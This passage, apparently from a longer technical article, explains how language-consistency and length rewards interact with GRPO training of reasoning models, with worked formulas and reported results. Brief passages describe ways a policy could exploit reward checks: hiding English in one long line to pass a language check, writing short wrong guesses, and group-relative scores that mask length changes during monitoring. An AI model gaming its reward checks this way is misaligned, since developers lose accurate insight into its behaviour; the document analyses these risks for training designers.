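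Wang and colleagues also replaced the threshold with a bonus proportional to the share of target-language lines, similar to R1's fraction. The model switched language faster, but its accuracy was lower throughout training. They think it switched before learning to reason well in the new language. R1 may have avoided this problem because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on readable examples.

A policy could also exploit a line-based check by putting its English into one very long line. The longest lines did grow, from an average of 178 tokens in French with the accuracy reward alone to 223 with the line-based reward. Wang and colleagues ran langdetect on the longest lines and found the target language in at least 96.7% of them. The policy might have learned to fool langdetect, but a separate language model found mixing in only 0.7% to 1.6% of those lines.

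### Does mixing languages help reasoning?

Xie and colleagues found that responses to their logic puzzles generally scored lower when they contained certain foreign-language words. They concluded that mixing languages hinders reasoning and called for a penalty. Their finding is only a correlation, and hard puzzles could cause both the mixing and the low scores. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did find more mixing on harder tasks.

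*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best controlled test, which used QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The model switched language at least once on 77.4% of the Chinese versions of problems from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, although only 4.3% of its tokens were in another language. Many switches were brief borrowings, such as the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous.

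Li and colleagues then blocked the model from writing any English words in its answers to the Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, but accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination improved. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages would help. Using it to guide the model's output raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

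Language mixing can improve answers, but a language reward may hurt performance less than the drop on MATH500 suggests. That drop came from blocking words in a finished model that had learned to rely on them, whereas a model trained with a language reward has time to adapt. DeepSeek trained a model this way in its ablation and found only a slight loss on coding.

Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints from another model's reinforcement learning. Mixed-language responses consistently earned higher rewards than single-language ones in the same group, so GRPO made mixing more common. This comparison answers the objection to Xie and colleagues' result, because every response in a group addresses the same question, but it does not prove that mixing caused the better answers.

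How much a model appears to mix languages also depends on the measure. On Chinese prompts, Li and colleagues found language switches on 27.1% of problems for R1 and 10.9% for R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. But only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in another language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. R1's reward is based on the proportion of words in the target language, so a model that switches often but briefly loses little reward. Li and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which may also have affected the results.

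The much larger losses in M-Thinker come mainly from changing the reasoning language, since the alternative was reasoning entirely in English. Dobler and colleagues measured this loss more broadly, with nine models and eleven training languages. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and, only if the answer was correct, another half point for reasoning in the rewarded language. They chose this setup after preliminary runs in languages with little training data collapsed or overfitted to the format reward.

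On languages seen in training, rewarding English reasoning beat rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. These averages exclude combinations of model and language where either reward failed to control the reasoning language.

When training covers only one language, a language-consistency reward can teach a model to reason in that language instead of the prompt's language. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language, but models trained on a single language used that language for 51% of responses to prompts in unseen languages and the prompt's language for only 35%. Training on all eleven languages together made the models match the prompt consistently, even in languages they had not trained on.

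A developer who only cares about accuracy has little reason to add a language reward, because some language mixing helps on some problems and these models usually reason better in English. The reason to add one is to make the reasoning readable for the people who have to read it.

### What the reward does to the chain of thought

A chain of thought in one language is easier for users to follow and for developers to check. But R1's language-consistency reward directly trains the wording of the reasoning, which R1-Zero's rewards did not. It makes some wordings more likely than others, whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

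Rewarding the choice of language puts less pressure on the content than rewarding particular reasoning steps would, but the Thai example shows how much a crude language check can still distort the text.

Changing the language a model writes in may also leave much of its internal processing unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared their line-trained model's internal representations with its representations of English. In the middle layers, which earlier work associates with reasoning, the alignment with English was about as strong as in the model trained only for accuracy, which reasons in English. The two models differed mainly in the upper layers, which produce the wording. A chain of thought written entirely in Thai is readable, but its language is not good evidence that the model worked the problem out in Thai.

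### Language in tool calls

Language errors can also break calls to external tools, where the model has to fill in arguments such as the item to order. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, give the example of a Spanish user who asks for "pan sin gluten". The model picks the right function but enters "gluten-free bread", which may match nothing in a Spanish catalogue. A reward for the language of the chain of thought would not catch this error, because it is in a single field of the output.

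The check must also skip fields that have to stay as they are, such as identifiers, many names and fixed codes. Dates and food items may need to follow the user's language. Chauhan and colleagues used the tool specifications to decide which values to translate when they built their test set.

One study trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with GRPO on Spanish requests and compared three rewards. The simplest gave 2 for a fully correct function call, 0 when only the language was wrong, and −1 for other failures. A staged reward gave credit for each stage the call got right, and the most detailed reward scored the language of each argument separately. Language consistency rose from 61.3% with the simplest reward to 72.2% with the staged one and 74.0% with the most detailed. The share of fully correct calls rose from 43.3% to 51.0% and then 55.3%. Coarse rewards hold GRPO back here because many responses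 in a group receive the same score, which hides the differences between them.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct calls, did even better. With the best checkpoint of each run, it reached 79.1% consistency and 67.4% fully correct calls. But it lowered accuracy on English mathematics problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 70.4%.

In Chauhan and colleagues' results, GRPO and fine-tuning have nearly identical averages for Italian, Dutch and French (57.7% and 57.9%), although the paper suggests that GRPO transfers better to new languages. Its comparison with PPO also lists GRPO at 81.2% consistency and 66.9% correct calls, well above the figures it gives elsewhere for what appears to be the same setup. Until that discrepancy is resolved, it is uncertain whether GRPO or fine-tuning produces more correct calls. If correct example calls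 are available, fine-tuning on them is the simpler first step, followed by a check that the model has kept its other abilities.

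## The length reward

A length reward scores a response by how many tokens it uses. Developers may add one to stop runaway responses that reach the token limit without giving an answer, to shorten correct responses and so save time and money, or to let users request a length, such as 1,000 tokens, and get roughly that. A formula that suits one of these purposes can do harm when used for another. Responses can also grow without any length reward because of how GRPO averages over tokens.

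### Stopping runaway responses

Training code caps the length of each response. A response that hits the cap has usually not reached its answer, and the usual practice is to score it as a failure. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this adds noise, because it can punish sound reasoning for being long. Suppose two responses follow the same correct argument under a cap of 20,480 tokens. One finishes after 20,000 tokens and passes, while the other needs 21,000, so it is cut off and fails. GRPO then applies a negative advantage to all of the second response's tokens, even though its reasoning is correct.

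The simplest remedy is to leave truncated responses out of the loss, which Yu and colleagues call overlong filtering. This removes the false signal, but also any pressure against responses that are long because they repeat themselves. Yu and colleagues observed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. The implementer must also decide whether a filtered response still counts towards its group's mean and standard deviation, because that affects the advantages of the other responses in the group.

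DAPO, the GRPO variant that the paper introduces, uses a soft overlong penalty. It adds the following score to the accuracy reward of a response of length $L$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(L)=\begin{cases}0, & L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-L}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<L\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & L>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

Yu and colleagues set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ to 4,096. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens therefore receive no penalty, and the score then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480.

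- At 16,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.
- At 18,432 tokens, it is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5.
- At 21,000 tokens, it is −1. In their runs generation stopped at 20,480, where the middle line of the formula also gives −1.

DAPO's accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the length penalty, a correct response scores at least 0 in total and a wrong one at most −1, so a correct response always scores higher than a wrong one. The penalty can still give a correct response a negative advantage, which makes that response less likely. In a group with six correct responses under 16,384 tokens, one correct response of 18,432 tokens and one short wrong response, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and −1, and the advantages are +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56, respectively. Without the penalty, the long correct response would have an advantage of +0.38.

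On a hard question, the same penalty may have no effect. If the 18,432-token response is the only correct one and the other seven are short and wrong, its advantage is +2.65 with or without the penalty. When a group has only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't change the advantages. The penalty therefore discourages long correct responses mainly when the policy can also produce shorter correct ones.

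DAPO's dynamic sampling further limits which responses the length penalty affects, because it replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong with newly sampled questions. If all 16 responses to a question are correct and half of them run past 16,384 tokens, DAPO discards the group and the policy learns nothing about length from it.

### The DAPO experiment

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. At each step, they sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions and updated the model 16 times. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, running the test 32 times and averaging the scores. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it and adds one more.

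| Configuration | What the addition does | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | leaves truncated responses out of the loss | 36 |
| + looser upper clip | raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
| + soft overlong penalty | adds the score defined above | 41 |
| + token-level averaging | gives every token equal weight, whatever the length of its response | 42 |
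| + dynamic sampling | replaces unanimous groups | 50 |

The two length measures account for 9 of the 20 points gained, but that share depends on the order in which the changes were added. Yu and colleagues tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, so dynamic sampling might have added more or less than 8 points if it had come first. The test also has so few problems that each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Repeating the test reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not from the small number of problems or from differences between training runs. Token-level averaging added only one point, and Yu and colleagues value it more for making training stable.

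It is also unclear whether DAPO kept filtering truncated responses out of the loss after adding the soft penalty. If it did, their own penalties could not make those responses less likely. DAPO's final objective has no term that excludes truncated responses, which suggests that the penalty replaced the filter.

The scores date from March 2025, when 50% was a strong result for this base model. DeepSeek's own R1-Zero-style run on it had reached 47%. Later that year, *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Song and Zheng, 2025) listed a model with only 1.5 billion parameters at 49.6%. Although 50% is no longer a good target, the table still shows how each change affected one model.

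### Shortening correct responses

Wrong responses tend to be much longer than correct ones. When Song and Zheng tested the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on AIME 2024, its correct responses averaged 19,315 characters and its wrong ones 52,376. Hard problems explain part of this gap, but correct responses were usually shorter even among responses to the same question. A model that is stuck often keeps writing until it hits the limit, so the gap does not show that writing less makes a model more accurate.

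Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares lengths within the group. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) defines, for each response,

$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

A correct response gets $\lambda_i$. A wrong one gets the lower of $\lambda_i$ and 0. If all the responses have the same length, they all get 0. The training code multiplies this score by a weight and adds the result to the accuracy reward.

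The scores in Group B, the eight correct responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, fall evenly from +0.5 to −0.5. They would be the same if the lengths were 1,000, 1,001 and so on up to 1,007, so being seven tokens shorter would raise a response's score as much as being 7,000 tokens shorter does here, even before GRPO rescales the rewards.

Wrong answers get no bonus for brevity, presumably so that the policy can't earn reward by guessing quickly. Subtracting the group mean partly undoes this. If all eight responses in Group B were wrong, the four shorter ones would score 0 and the others between −0.07 and −0.5. The mean would be −0.14, so the four shorter responses would have positive advantages. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each of the four would get +0.78 and the longest response −1.96, however small the weight on length. Kimi's algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide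 by the standard deviation, so the effect stays proportional to the weight. Under both algorithms, the policy learns to write shorter wrong answers on questions it cannot solve.

In Moonshot's preliminary experiments, the length penalty slowed early training, so the team trained without it at first, then added it at a constant weight. To make a model with short reasoning, they added a separate phase after normal training, with the length score and a much lower token cap. The resulting short version of Kimi k1.5 scored 60.8% on AIME and 94.6% on MATH500. Because that phase changed both the cap and the reward, these scores can't isolate the effect of the length score. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* also describes a simpler alternative without a length reward, which samples eight responses per question and fine-tunes on the shortest correct one.

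Song and Zheng avoid rewarding short wrong answers by waiting until the policy has mastered the question. Their reward adds a length term only when every response in the group is correct:

$$\hat r_i=r_i+w\Big(1-\frac{L_i}{L_{\text{cap}}}\Big)\ \text{ if all } G \text{ answers are correct, and } \hat r_i=r_i \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $r_i$ is the accuracy reward, $w$ is a weight and $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the maximum length. The first stage trained a 7-billion-parameter model for accuracy on about 59,000 problems. A shorter second stage used this reward on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. Responses quickly became shorter, while average accuracy on five benchmarks went from 55.3% to 56.1%. The gain could be noise, but there is no sign of a loss in accuracy.

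This reward cannot work with DAPO's dynamic sampling, which discards the groups where the length term applies. Song and Zheng used dynamic sampling in their first stage, then relaxed it in the second to drop only groups with no correct answer. Adding this kind of length reward to a DAPO configuration requires the same change.

### A cutoff instead of a length term

A more recent method shortens responses much further without adding any length term. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRiMS*, use a plain accuracy reward of 1 or 0 and set a tight cutoff for each group:

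$$L_{\text{cutoff}}=\begin{cases}2{,}048, & \text{if some correct response is shorter than 2,048 tokens}\\ 4{,}096, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A response that has not answered by the cutoff scores 0. If one response solves a problem in 1,500 tokens, another that needs 3,000 counts as a failure. Bian and colleagues chose 4,096 tokens after sampling hundreds of responses per problem and finding that the shortest correct one was typically no longer than that.

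The target is the "minimal sufficient length", the length of the shortest correct response as the number of samples grows without limit. Taken literally, this target is nearly trivial, because a policy that gives every token nonzero probability will eventually guess the right answer without reasoning. In practice, it is estimated from 512 samples.

The table compares the R1 distillations before training, after TRiMS, and after Laser, a competing method for shortening reasoning. The averages are over five mathematics benchmarks.

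| Model and training | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 47.9 | 8,132 | 29.2 | 12,303 |
| 1.5B, Laser | 50.4 | 4,253 | 30.4 | 5,713 |
| 1.5B, TRiMS | 51.1 | 1,336 | 29.8 | 2,197 |
| 7B, before training | 62.2 | 6,668 | 51.7 | 10,689 |
| 7B, Laser | 66.1 | 2,856 | 51.7 | 4,861 |
| 7B, TRiMS | 63.3 | 1,027 | 49.6 | 1,531 |

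A reduction of more than 80% with no loss in average accuracy is impressive, but the comparison is with untrained starting models, which ordinary reinforcement learning would also have improved. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on the same dataset, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. In Song and Zheng's tests, it averaged 56.9% on these five benchmarks and scored 43.1% on AIME 2024. Different teams ran the two evaluations, but their scores for the starting model are within about a point of each other. TRiMS may therefore have scored around 6 points lower on average, and 13 points lower on AIME, than a model trained on the same data with more room to reason.

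TRiMS relies on punishing sound reasoning for its length, which Yu and colleagues tried to avoid in DAPO. The two findings are compatible because the projects used different starting models and had different goals. DAPO trains a base model that is still learning to reason at length, so a length cutoff destroys useful examples. TRiMS starts from models that already reason at length and can often solve the same problem briefly, so marking the long version as failed teaches the policy to prefer the short one. When no short solution turns up, the policy gets no reward for a long one.

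The tight cutoff leaves many groups with just one correct response, and GRPO gives that response a very large advantage. Bian and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This halved the largest advantage, from 3.75 to 1.88. In the run that kept the group's own standard deviation, reward dropped sharply near step 280.

### Hitting a requested length

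Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt. They append "Think for $n$ tokens" to each question, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and reward a response of length $L$ as follows:

$$R_{\text{exact}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n-L|,\qquad \alpha=0.0003$$

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer that misses it by 3,333 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong answer of exactly the right length. With an extreme target, a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one. For example, if the target is 100 tokens, a correct response of 3,900 tokens scores −0.14, while a wrong response of 100 tokens scores 0.

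Their second reward treats $n$ as a maximum:

$$R_{\max}=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\times\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n-L)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With the same α and a limit of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. Because a correct answer at the limit still gets 0.5, one that runs slightly over scores higher than a wrong answer. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided a hard limit because GRPO learns from differences between rewards.

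Training DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview for 700 steps with the exact reward produced L1-Exact, and another 120 steps with the maximum reward produced L1-Max. On four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Exact averaged 41.2% with 758 tokens and L1-Max averaged 46.2% with 720. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same size without long reasoning, averaged 41.0% with 752. L1-Max can use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones, whereas L1-Exact has to use its full allowance on every problem.

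At longer budgets, L1-Max matched a baseline trained from the same starting model for accuracy alone under a 4,000-token limit, and L1-Exact came within about one percentage point of it. That limit left the baseline little room to reason. The original DeepScaleR model, with its 24,000-token limit, remained more accurate.

Aggarwal and Welleck report a length error of about 3% on mathematics and 20% to 40% on other kinds of task. They calculate this error by averaging response lengths over a dataset and comparing the average with the target. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens half the time and 3,000 the other half would therefore have no error at a target of 2,000. For anyone who has to guarantee a token budget, the share of individual responses that exceed it is a more useful measure.

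A larger system has also used the recipe. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Korean company Naver, describes about 300 steps with the exact reward followed by about 100 with the maximum one. To speed up learning, Naver drew the budget from five fixed values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens instead of from a continuous range.

### What happens to wrong answers

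The next table applies each method to the same group of four responses, two correct and two wrong. The requested length is 2,000 tokens for the two L1 rewards, and the weight on Kimi's length score is 1. Each cell gives the total reward before normalization.

| Method | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's soft penalty | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
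| Kimi k1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Song and Zheng | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TRiMS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, exact length | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| L1, maximum length | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

DAPO's penalty and L1's exact reward apply to right and wrong answers alike. This makes sense for DAPO because a runaway response is wasteful whatever its answer would have been. It makes sense for L1's exact reward because a user who asks for a certain length should get it even when the answer is wrong. The drawback is that a group with no correct answers still produces a training signal for length, so on very hard questions the policy is trained only to hit the target length. DAPO avoids this by discarding such groups.

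Methods that reward brevity have more reason to treat correct and wrong answers differently, since the easiest way to write a short response is to guess. L1's maximum-length reward multiplies the length term by accuracy, so every wrong answer gets 0. Kimi's rule only withholds the brevity bonus from wrong answers, so a long wrong answer still scores below a short wrong one.

After GRPO subtracts the mean, the long correct response has a positive advantage under Kimi's reward (0.5 against a mean of 0.375) but a negative one under TRiMS and L1's maximum reward, where the mean is 0.25. Training with those two rewards makes it less likely, only because the group contains a shorter correct response.

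### Scores that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the group's mean is harmless when each response's reward depends only on that response, but Kimi's score also depends on the lengths of the other responses in the group. If the longest response in Group B grows from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the score of the 7,000-token response rises from −0.36 to +0.31, although its text has not changed.

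Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO optimizes in such cases. Let own(y) be the reward that a response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other G − 1 responses can expect when y is in the group. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO on average raises or lowers the probability of y according to

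$$\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)$$

To increase the group's average reward, GRPO would have to use own(y) + ext(y), where own(y) is the response's own reward and ext(y) is its effect on the other responses' rewards. For an ordinary reward, ext(y) is constant, so leaving it out changes nothing. For a relative reward, GRPO rewards each response for beating the others, so a response gains by lowering their scores.

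Gao and colleagues prove this for any reward that treats the other responses symmetrically, which includes relative length scores. Their experiments tested other rewards. In one, Qwen3.5-9B had to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions. With two responses per question, GRPO settled on the majority answer and increased the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, and dividing by the standard deviation did not fix this. A corrected version, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.08.

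GRPO's comparison of responses within a group mostly has the effect on length that the developer wants. Suppose each response's length score is the share of other responses in the group that are longer. If no two responses are the same length, the average score is always 1/2, so shortening all of them doesn't change it. An algorithm that maximized the average would therefore learn nothing about length from this score. GRPO still favours shorter responses, and the formula shows that it strengthens the length score relative to accuracy by a factor of G/(G − 1), which is only 1.07 for groups of 16.

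Kimi's score always gives the longest response in a group −0.5, so Group B's longest response still scores −0.5 when it grows to 32,000 tokens. The group's average score rises from 0 to 0.29, because every response between the shortest and the longest is now short by comparison. Maximizing the average would therefore favour one very long response per group. GRPO subtracts the average from each score, so the longest response's advantage falls from −0.5 to −0.79 before any division by the standard deviation, which correctly discourages the extra length.

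Applying Team-GRPO here would be a mistake. It credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward:

$$A_i=R(\text{group})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without response } i)$$

where R is the total reward of the responses in brackets, scored as if they were the whole group. With Kimi's length score alone, the total is 2.32 with the 32,000-token response and 0 without it. The runaway response gets an advantage of +2.32, while the 1,000-token response gets only +0.04. The correction suits rewards such as diversity, where the developer cares about the set of responses as a whole. With length, the developer wants each response to be short.

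The cutoff in TRiMS also depends on the group. Suppose three of eight responses are correct, one with 1,500 tokens and two with 3,000. Under a fixed cutoff of 4,096 tokens, the short response's reward would exceed the group mean by 0.625. In TRiMS, the short response triggers the lower cutoff, so the other two count as failures and its reward exceeds the mean by 0.875. GRPO therefore reinforces the short response more strongly, which again pushes towards brevity.

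Relative scores make a run harder to monitor. If every response in an all-correct group becomes half as long, each one's Kimi score stays the same, so the reward curve may stay flat while responses become much shorter or longer. Tracking length therefore requires logging token counts separately for correct and wrong responses. Scores on a fixed scale, such as L1's distance from a target or Song and Zheng's share of the maximum length, change when the whole group gets shorter, but GRPO still removes that common change from the advantages when it subtracts the mean.

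## Dividing by the standard deviation when answers are right or wrong

When accuracy is the only reward and every score is 0 or 1, the advantages in a group depend only on the share of its responses that are correct. Let $\hat p$ be that share, so two correct responses out of eight give $\hat p=0.25$. This share estimates $p$, the policy's probability of answering the question correctly.

The mean reward is $\hat p$. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the mean squared reward is also $\hat p$. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, which gives

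$$\operatorname{std}=\sqrt{\hat p-\hat p^2}=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

A correct response scores $1-\hat p$ above the mean and a wrong one $\hat p$ below it. Dividing both by the standard deviation gives GRPO's advantages:

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

Dr. GRPO skips the division and uses $1-\hat p$ and $-\hat p$ directly. For groups of eight, the two methods compare as follows.

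| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard deviation | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Dr. GRPO, correct | Dr. GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage in absolute value. When only one of $G$ responses is correct, or only one is wrong, that response's advantage under GRPO has size $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses and 3.87 for sixteen.

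Some projects, including DAPO, score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. Under GRPO this doesn't change the advantages. The new reward is $2r-1$, so each response's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double, and the factor of 2 cancels. With one correct response out of eight, the mean becomes −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.66, so the correct response still gets an advantage of 1.75 / 0.66 = +2.65.

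Dr. GRPO does not cancel the doubling, so the same response's advantage goes from +0.875 to +1.75 and the gradient doubles too. Optimizers such as AdamW remove most of a constant factor like this because they rescale gradients by their recent size. But switching to ±1 still halves the relative weight of a KL penalty or a format bonus whose coefficient stays the same.

### How strongly each question moves the policy

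The advantage $A_i$ shows how strongly training makes response $i$ more or less likely. Let $s_i$ be the direction of weight change that makes response $i$ more likely. Ignoring clipping, the KL term and the averaging over tokens, the whole question's update is the average of $A_i s_i$ over the group.

Correct responses make up a share $\hat p$ of that average, and they all have the same advantage. Their part of the update is therefore $\hat p\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ times their average direction. The wrong responses contribute the same factor with a minus sign. Writing $\sigma$ for the group's standard deviation,

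$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the GRPO identity for any group size and any model. It describes the standard deviation as the size of the learning signal, which is exactly true in its one-parameter example, where the bracket always equals 1. In a language model, the bracket also varies from question to question, so two groups with the same $\sigma$ can produce updates of different lengths.

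The identity explains how very hard and very easy questions can gain weight while their updates stay small. When one response out of eight is correct, $\sigma$ is 0.33 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.11, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 when four are correct. The hard question's update is therefore 66% as large as the evenly split question's under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO, which does not.

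### What the two methods optimize on average

A single group is random, so the long-run effect depends on the average over all the groups that the policy might produce. If training multiplies each response's direction by its reward and averages, the result is the gradient of $p$, the direction that raises the chance of a correct answer fastest. Subtracting the group mean only multiplies this by $(G-1)/G$. Dr. GRPO stops there. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

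$$\mathbb E[g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}]=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla p,\qquad \mathbb E[g_{\text{GRPO}}]\approx\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

Dr. GRPO therefore raises average accuracy, and a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every question. GRPO with large groups raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The weight on a small gain in $p$ is 2.0 at $p = 50\%$ and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so a small gain at 5% counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%.

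This effect is much weaker with groups of eight. At $p=0.05$, about two thirds of the groups contain no correct response and produce no update. The average weight over all possible groups is 2.5 at $p=0.05$ and 1.9 at $p=0.5$, a ratio of only 1.3. As $p$ falls towards zero, the weight approaches $\sqrt 7$, or 2.65, whereas the large-group formula grows without limit.

The next table gives the average size of a question's update as a percentage of the update at $p=0.5$. These percentages hold if the contrast between correct and wrong responses is equally strong on every question.

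| Chance of a correct answer | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 25% | 44% |

Bay and Yearick treat the difference between the last two columns as a shortfall to fix with more responses per question. They calculate that a question the model answers correctly 50% of the time needs 11 responses to get 95% of the large-group update, while one it answers correctly 5% of the time needs 69. The extra responses are worthwhile only if the developer wants the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions.

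The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depends on the mix of questions. Big-Math contains 215,608 mathematics problems, each labelled with how often Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. With very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so the difference between the two methods is modest at the group sizes most projects use.

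### Is the extra weight useful?

The simulation also gives the clearest argument for dividing. Bay and Yearick replaced the language model with 6,000 separate questions, each with one adjustable number that sets its chance of a correct answer. They drew the starting difficulties from Big-Math and trained for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

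Some of GRPO's lead may come from taking larger steps on all questions. Since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update at the same learning rate. If the learning rates were matched on evenly split questions, GRPO would still move about a third faster on questions the policy solves 5% of the time, based on the table above. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, so Dr. GRPO should eventually catch up in this setting.

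The simulation also leaves out the main reason to care how questions are weighted. Its questions share no parameters, so progress on one never helps or hurts another. In a language model they do share parameters, and training on a question the policy can hardly solve may slow progress on one where it would learn more.

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight a "question-level difficulty bias". When they derive the update from the goal of maximizing expected reward, it contains no standard deviation. The extra weight is a bias only relative to that goal. A developer could choose GRPO's weighting on purpose if they preferred a policy that sometimes solves every problem to one that reliably solves most of them.

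A more practical objection is that division magnifies scoring errors in lopsided groups. Suppose all eight responses are correct but the checker fails to parse one of them. GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group. Under Dr. GRPO the two values are −0.875 and −0.5, a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.65. A lucky guess that is the only correct response to a hard question gets the same amplification in the positive direction.

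Experiments on language models have not yet settled how dividing by the standard deviation affects training. Dr. GRPO kept its accuracy in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but it removes both this division and the division by response length, so their comparison with GRPO cannot isolate the effect of either.

### A batch-wide standard deviation

A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes over a whole batch. If 40% of the responses in a batch are correct, the divisor is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6}$, or 0.49, for every question. The lone correct response in a group of eight then gets an advantage of +1.79, compared with +2.65 under GRPO.

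All questions in the batch share one divisor, so their relative weights are the same as under Dr. GRPO. Scoring answers ±1 instead of 0 and 1 still has no effect, because it doubles both the differences between rewards and the batch's standard deviation. But the divisor changes during training. When 95% of responses are correct, it falls to 0.22, so the few groups that still contain a wrong answer produce larger updates than they would have with the earlier divisor.

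Bian and colleagues used this version in TRiMS to limit the advantage of a lone correct response. The maximum advantage in their GRPO run was 3.75, which is what one correct response out of sixteen gets when the code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$. The maximum with batch-wide normalization was 1.88, which corresponds to a divisor of about 0.5.

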